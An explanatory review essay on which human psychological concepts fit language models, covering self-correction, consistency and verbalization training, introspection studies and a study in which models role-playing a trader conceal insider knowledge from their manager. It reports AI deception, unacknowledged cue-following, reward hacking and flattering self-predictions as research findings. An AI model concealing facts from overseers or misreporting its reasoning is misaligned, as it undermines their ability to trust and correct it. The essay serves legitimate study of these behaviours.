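In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that asking models to review their reasoning without outside feedback generally failed to improve their answers and often made them worse. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. If a model got 80 of 100 questions right and could fix 6 of its 20 errors on review, challenging only the wrong answers would raise its score to 86, but only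 because someone already knew which answers were wrong.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns models without today's reasoning training. Reasoning models can reconsider before anyone challenges them, as R1 did with the Python question. But this makes "Are you sure?" an even worse test of self-correction, since the model may have already checked its answer and the question may add only the user's doubt.

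To test whether a model is checking its answer or deferring to the user, researchers could give copies of the model the same answer and vary only the request: "Please check this", "I think this is right, but please check it", or "I think this is wrong, please check it". Changes that appear only with the third request are probably responses to the user's opinion. Comparing how often wrong and right answers change would not be enough. A model that defers whenever it is uncertain would also change wrong answers more often, because it will usually be less certain when it is wrong.

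### Counterarguments, reviewers and tests

For models, the closest equivalent of considering the opposite is to write the best case against an answer before stating confidence in it. Models don't seem to share people's difficulty in finding opposing reasons, so there is little reason to expect that asking them for ten reasons will backfire as it does with people. The greater risk is that a fluent case against a correct answer will lead the model to change it. When Cox and colleagues edited Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning, this happened to most of its answers about anachronisms.

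An objection should lower a model's confidence only if it contains something the model had overlooked, since the model could probably write a persuasive objection even to a right answer. A model that loses confidence after every objection may still become better calibrated, as Koriat's participants did, if it was overconfident before. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy and calibration separately, or they may mistake a general loss of confidence for better judgement.

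A second model can review the answer without having written it. Its agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right when the two models share fewer mistakes. Suppose each gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. If both are instead wrong on 12% of the questions, both will be right on 72%, and that chance falls to 86%. Two models trained on much the same text may be closer to the second case.

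A reviewer can also introduce errors. If it persuades the first model to change right answers as well as wrong ones, the formula for "Are you sure?" applies.

Checks with tools are more reliable because a calculator's output doesn't depend on the model's earlier answer, so it adds information that another round of the model's own argument might not. For example, a calculator would have shown that GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9,677 was false.

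But correcting the multiplication wouldn't necessarily correct the answer. A model that still favoured "not prime" could drop 13 and propose another factor, changing its explanation but not its answer. A program that tests every possible factor up to the square root of 9,677 would settle the question. Similarly, running code against tests can show that the code is wrong, but if the model wrote the tests after the code, it may have written ones that the code was sure to pass. Tests that someone wrote beforehand are safer.

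Many decisions have no such test. The manager's employer can check whether Ruth ran a budget of a million, but no calculation can show whether the shared university determined the manager's decision.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can also train a model so that a cue no longer affects its answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a method that uses pairs of prompts, identical except for a biasing cue in one. The model learns to respond to the biased prompt with the reasoning it would give for the unbiased one.

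Suppose a model is asked, without a hint, which planet has the shortest day, and it explains why the answer is Jupiter. The developer then adds a hint that an expert favours Saturn, and trains the model to produce its original reasoning and answer anyway. The method is easy to apply because the target is the model's own unbiased response, so nobody has to know the correct answer. But this also means the method teaches consistency rather than accuracy. If the model had chosen Venus without the hint, the training would teach it to choose Venus with the hint as well.

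The researchers tested nine kinds of bias and found that training on one reduced biased reasoning on the other eight. This is better evidence of transfer than most studies of people provide, although a new kind of cue in a multiple-choice question differs less from the training than a business decision differs from a detective game. The researchers say that understanding why the training carries over will take more work.

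The method requires a prompt without the bias, which isn't always possible to write. A list of answers has to be in some order, for example, so there is no unbiased prompt for correcting a preference for the last option. Developers could instead train a model to give the same answer regardless of the order of the options, though they would still have to choose the target answer.

Some cues are worth considering. A model that has learned to ignore experts will be less biased by bad ones but will learn less from good ones. Self-blinding gives more control to the developer, who can decide each time what to hide.

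When consistency training works, it makes the explanation more faithful by changing the answer, because a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue leaves nothing out if the cue had no influence. When it fails, the explanation may be as misleading as before. The target reasoning never mentions the cue, since it comes from prompts without one, so the model gets no practice in reporting a cue's influence.

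### Training a model to mention a cue

Training can instead target the explanation. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when cues such as a professor's opinion had influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning in a setting where following other cues to wrong answers earned a high reward.

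The first stage of training raised the share of cue-driven answers in which the model acknowledged the cue from 8% to 43%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 94%. After both stages, the model followed a cue without saying so in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% when the first stage was skipped. When the researchers replaced the first stage with training to resist cues, the rate was 99%. The model stopped resisting cues under the new rewards and was no more open about following them.

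These figures also imply that the model trained to acknowledge cues still followed them almost every time. The training changed its explanations but didn't improve its answers. The acknowledgments are still useful, because a reader who learns that an answer came from a cue can discount it.

Such training could also teach a model to repeat a stock admission without making its explanations more accurate. Suppose a professor's opinion, given as a hint, favours a wrong option on 100 questions, and the model switches to that option on 40 and rejects it on 60. A model that always writes "the professor's opinion decided my answer" will acknowledge the hint in all 40 switches and get a perfect score on the usual measure. But it will also write this in the 60 cases where it rejected the option, when the statement is false. Researchers should count these false admissions as well as the cases where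 a model follows a hint without acknowledging it.

They should also test cues that the training didn't cover, including ones that work in the opposite direction, such as the opinion of a professor whom the prompt describes as usually wrong. If the model admits a cue's influence more often when the cue has a larger effect on its answers, the training has probably improved its explanations. If it mentions the professor every time, regardless of the effect, the user still has to remove the professor from the prompt and ask again to find out whether the cue changed the answer.

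## Which human concepts fit language models and which mislead

A psychological term is useful for describing a language model if it helps predict what the model will do. For example, if a model remembers its choice, deleting that choice from the conversation should make the model forget it and remove its influence, which a developer can test. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that researchers increasingly describe models in human terms. They think these terms are often useful, but that the assumptions behind them, such as that a model has to reason in ordinary language, can limit research.

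### Commitment

When people commit to an answer, they stop changing it and give less weight to evidence against it. Models' answers also often stop changing well before the chain of thought ends, but this doesn't mean they would resist a good argument. Editing the reasoning changed most of Qwen 2.5 7B's early answers about anachronisms, and Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight.

"Commitment" describes well when a model's answer settles, but it doesn't reliably indicate how firmly the model will hold that answer. Qwen may have been more firmly committed on questions about social norms, where edited reasoning changed few of its answers.

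### Motive

The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished a reason that merely makes an action look sensible from the reason someone acted, which must be one of the action's causes. Ruth's budget skills, for example, made hiring her look sensible but may not have caused the decision to hire her.

A motive should also lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Someone who lies to keep her winnings should stop if lying would cost her the money. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Yakov Shkolnikov ran a similar test on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger and bought shares. The trader's manager then asked whether it had known about the merger in advance.

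Some versions of the prompt gave the trader the objective of maximizing returns. When hiding the tip protected the trader's profits, this objective raised the preference for hiding it by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen, on positively worded questions. When hiding the tip forfeited the profits, the objective should have made the models more honest, but it still raised the preference for hiding the tip, by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen.

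The models may have taken the objective as a sign that they were playing an unscrupulous trader and answered in character. But they also did poorly on comprehension questions about which answer would cost money, so they may have misjudged which answer served the objective.

Another result looks more like a motive to mislead. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models' answers therefore depended on whether a lie could deceive anyone. The effect was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the questions were worded negatively.

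Shkolnikov argues that even this doesn't show that the model has an objective of its own, because the objective could have come from the prompt or the training data. Rationalization doesn't require such an objective anyway. People favoured evidence for an answer that a cue had suggested to them, even though they had no obvious stake in whether the answer was right.

### Memory of a choice

A person who secretly picks a number will normally still remember it when asked later. The same two models did not retain a choice when Shkolnikov told them to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Their later answers ranged across all ten.

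With its parameters fixed, a model's state depends only on the text it has processed. Every run had the same text up to the question about the choice, so each model was in the same state every time it reached that question. The different answers therefore couldn't have come from different earlier choices, and the models had no particular choice to retrieve until they wrote one.

When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models could track it. Shkolnikov also let the models pick an option by random sampling, then added the pick to the conversation. The models' later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time.

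When asked why they had chosen an option, the models also gave reasons for whichever one the conversation showed as their choice. If the prompt had supplied a reason with the choice, such as that the option was an even number, they repeated it. The reasons they invented may partly explain why they gave some options a higher probability, but not why the random draw landed on a particular one.

A reasoning model could avoid this problem by writing its number in its chain of thought. It could then retrieve that choice, as long as the developer kept the text in the context.

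A choice may affect people even after they forget it. Cushman cites a 2001 study in which choosing changed people's preferences even when they couldn't remember what they had chosen, but later work with amnesia patients found this change only when the patients remembered their choices correctly. A developer can remove a model's choice completely by deleting it from the context, along with any later text that reveals it.

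The closest human theory to what these models do is probably self-perception, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. Bem thought that people work out their own attitudes by observing their behaviour, much as an outsider would. Cushman objects that choosing something also makes people more likely to choose it again, so the choice must change more than how they describe themselves. With a model, rereading the transcript could explain both the change in self-description and the repeated choice.

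### Discomfort at inconsistency

Cognitive dissonance arises when someone's actions don't make sense given her beliefs and desires. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory, didn't think that every mismatch between attitudes was uncomfortable. According to Cushman, he mocked an earlier theory by pointing out that he liked chicken, and chickens liked chicken food, but he didn't like chicken food. People report that dissonance feels unpleasant, and physiological measurements and brain imaging support their reports.

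The concept applies to a model only if the model has an internal state that appears when its statements conflict and fades when it revises one of them. Suppressing that state should also make revision less likely, which researchers could test by steering.

The essay experiments measured only the revision, and GPT-4o's ratings moved even when it hadn't written the essay. People don't clearly behave as the theory predicts either. In the 39-laboratory study, reminding students that they could refuse made no detectable difference.

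A model can also contradict itself in separate conversations with no sign of strain. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave incompatible answers about the river and the salt flat, and neither conversation contained the other answer, whereas a person who gave both answers in one afternoon would probably notice the contradiction.

### Self-knowledge

People explained their own choices of homes and films more accurately than observers did. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models have a similar advantage.

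Researchers studied nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of several academic subjects. The researchers then asked the model to predict its own rates. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

The table gives the average correlation between various predictions and a model's actual behaviour, where 1 means the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly and 0 means they didn't track it at all.

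| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
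| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions made the predictions more accurate, but asking a model about itself didn't. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most capable models weren't clearly better at predicting their own behaviour, though the results were too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

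Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants. Nisbett and Wilson's similar claim about people was too strong, but it seems to fit these models fairly well.

The human and machine tests weren't equivalent, however. People described choices they had just made, while models had to predict their own behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation for a single answer doesn't contain an overall rate of behaviour, so a model may have nothing to inspect.

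They also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### The dispute over introspection

A model that can't predict its general behaviour might still be able to report what is happening inside it now. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires such a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to be inferred from text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. It isn't introspecting if it writes about bread only because a researcher has activated the concept of bread.

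In the main experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought" into its activations. He added a concept on some trials and asked the model whether it noticed anything. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

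Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open-weight models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection between 4% and 54% of the time, depending on which layer they changed. It never reported an injection in the 30 trials without one. But it named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

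Qwen's wrong guesses usually came about 12 words into its reply, and its right ones often came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen replied, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. The model therefore seems to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has affected them and then make up an explanation.

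Even when the models denied noticing an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" at least ten times as strongly as without one. Similarly, people's pupils widened after swaps they hadn't reported.

Qwen was also suggestible. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even in a setting where it distinguished the two better, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

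Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that someone who is really introspecting can't be mistaken about whose state it is. A person who feels uncertain, for example, can't be wrong about who is uncertain. But a model that judges its state from a conversation could make the same judgement about any system that had written the same text. Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a lasting subject, which current models lack. A model can write as though it were such a subject, but that doesn't show it is one, just as a fictional character's diary doesn't show that the character exists.

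Comsa and Shanahan use a less demanding definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Their definition doesn't require a model to have immediate access to its states, or better access than an observer has. Zakharova objects that definitions like this would count many ordinary systems that monitor and regulate themselves as introspective.

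Song and colleagues also think the definition is too weak. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), they asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models did no better than chance or than other models judging the same text.

A model's account of its reasoning is more valuable if it contains information that an observer couldn't get from the text. The injection experiments suggest that models sometimes have such information, but it may be very limited. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. The trained model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple probe could find the altered sentence 37% of the time even in a network with random weights,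 compared with 11% for guessing. The change leaves such an obvious trace that locating it doesn't suggest a model can explain why it chose an answer.

Training can also make reports accurate for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training taught models to report an internal signal without relying on it. Changing the signal during training fixed this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

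### Are the written steps thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking. They accept that writing this text improves answers but don't think readers can use it to judge whether an answer is right.

In one study, the main evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve the maze, so a program could check whether the steps the models wrote were valid. The models sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid search.

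The researchers then trained other models on examples in which the search steps came from a different maze. These models did at least as well as the ones trained on correct steps. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, so the models may have benefited from a consistent pattern regardless of what the steps meant. The length of a search also didn't reliably reflect how hard the maze was. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long searches for an empty grid, where the path is obvious.

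These experiments show that a model can learn to use steps that make no sense as reasoning, but they do not show that ordinary language models do this. When GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers, replacing its working with random text destroyed its accuracy, so the content of the working must have mattered.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that an "aha" in a chain of thought can't mark a sudden realization, because the only difference for the model's next step is one more word in its context. But the model's internal computation could have changed before it wrote the word. On recall questions, though not on harder ones, R1's written reconsiderations were more common just after a large shift in the probe's prediction.

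Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability because it does a task differently from people. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way. By the same reasoning, a model that rereads its earlier choice has a kind of memory of it, because the text preserves the choice and guides later answers.

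A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, models often seem better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers ask the models which sentence is better.

Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that the correlation between models' predictions and their actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when they asked which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, instead of asking for a rate. Asking for a rate had understated how well the models could predict their behaviour, although the predictions may have relied on information about AI assistants in general.

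A model can have a real ability and still describe it badly. Millière and Rathkopf give good reasons to use some psychological terms for what models can do, but those reasons don't justify trusting a model's account of how it does those things. Kambhampati and colleagues report that showing people a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were right.

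### What rationalization is for

Cushman thinks rationalization helps people by turning instincts, habits and social norms into beliefs they can reason with. In Fiji, for example, taboos discourage pregnant women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman who obeys the taboo just because others do may conclude that the seafood is dangerous. That belief wasn't why she avoided it, but it is usually true, and she can also infer from it that she shouldn't feed the seafood to someone who is ill.

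This works only if the original behaviour was sensible. In a commentary on Cushman, Thomas and Sarnecka add that rationalization sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose instead that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade, which would explain why people look for support for conclusions they already hold. The manager's memo fits this theory well, since she needed the personnel department to accept it. But if writing the memo leads her to look for budget skills in future candidates, it has also given her a usable belief, as Cushman's theory suggests. Cushman regards the two explanations as compatible.

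A model doesn't carry a new belief into later conversations unless a developer saves it or trains the model on it. An invented reason could still be useful within one conversation. Researchers could test this by asking the model a related question, with the reason either left in the conversation or deleted. GPT-4's false multiplication, though, would presumably make its next answer worse.

Recalling an answer takes less computation than deriving it, which could explain why models commit to some answers early. Saving computation can't explain why they then rationalize those answers at length, because writing the justifications takes extra computation.

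Imitation better explains the justifications. People often state a conclusion and then defend it, and models learn from what people write. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly suggest that chains of thought sound human because they imitate "cultural routines" in the training data.

Training could also reward models for sounding convincing, if the people or models that score their answers prefer persuasive reasons. But models don't need such a reward to learn to rationalize, because Howe and Carroll's models learned to justify breaking their principles when the reward depended on the answer and not on the quality of the argument. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, a common training method also encourages longer text by dividing the reward for a correct answer equally among all the tokens.

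To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train three copies of a model that has only learned to predict text. They would reward the first for correct answers, the second for correct answers with a penalty for length, and the third for reasoning that convinces a judge. If the original model already defended hinted answers without mentioning the hint, imitation would be enough to explain rationalization. If this behavior became common only in the third copy, the reward for persuasion would be the likelier cause. If the length penalty removed most of the text written after the model had settled on an answer, and accuracy did not fall, that text was probably not helping the model compute its answer.

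### Testing the concepts through remedies

Each of the five concepts predicts that a particular remedy will work on models. Researchers have tested all of these predictions at least indirectly:

| Concept | Prediction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Hiding a model's first answer will make it weigh opposing evidence fairly | Partly. Gemma stopped favouring its answer, but gave opposing advice too much weight |
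| Motive | Making concealment costly will reverse the effect of a profit objective | No. The effect shrank but didn't reverse, though the models may have misunderstood the payoffs |
| Memory of a choice | Deleting a choice from the conversation will remove its influence | Yes. Gemma's bias towards its first answer disappeared, and so did the mistakes GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies |
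| Discomfort at inconsistency | An essay won't change a model's ratings if someone else wrote it | No. GPT-4o's ratings still moved towards the essay |
| Self-knowledge | Asking a model about itself will predict its behaviour better than asking about AI agents in general | No. Blandfort and Pawar found the general question at least as accurate, and less flattering |
| Self-knowledge | Training a model to report an internal signal will make its reports depend on that signal | Only when researchers also changed the signal during training |
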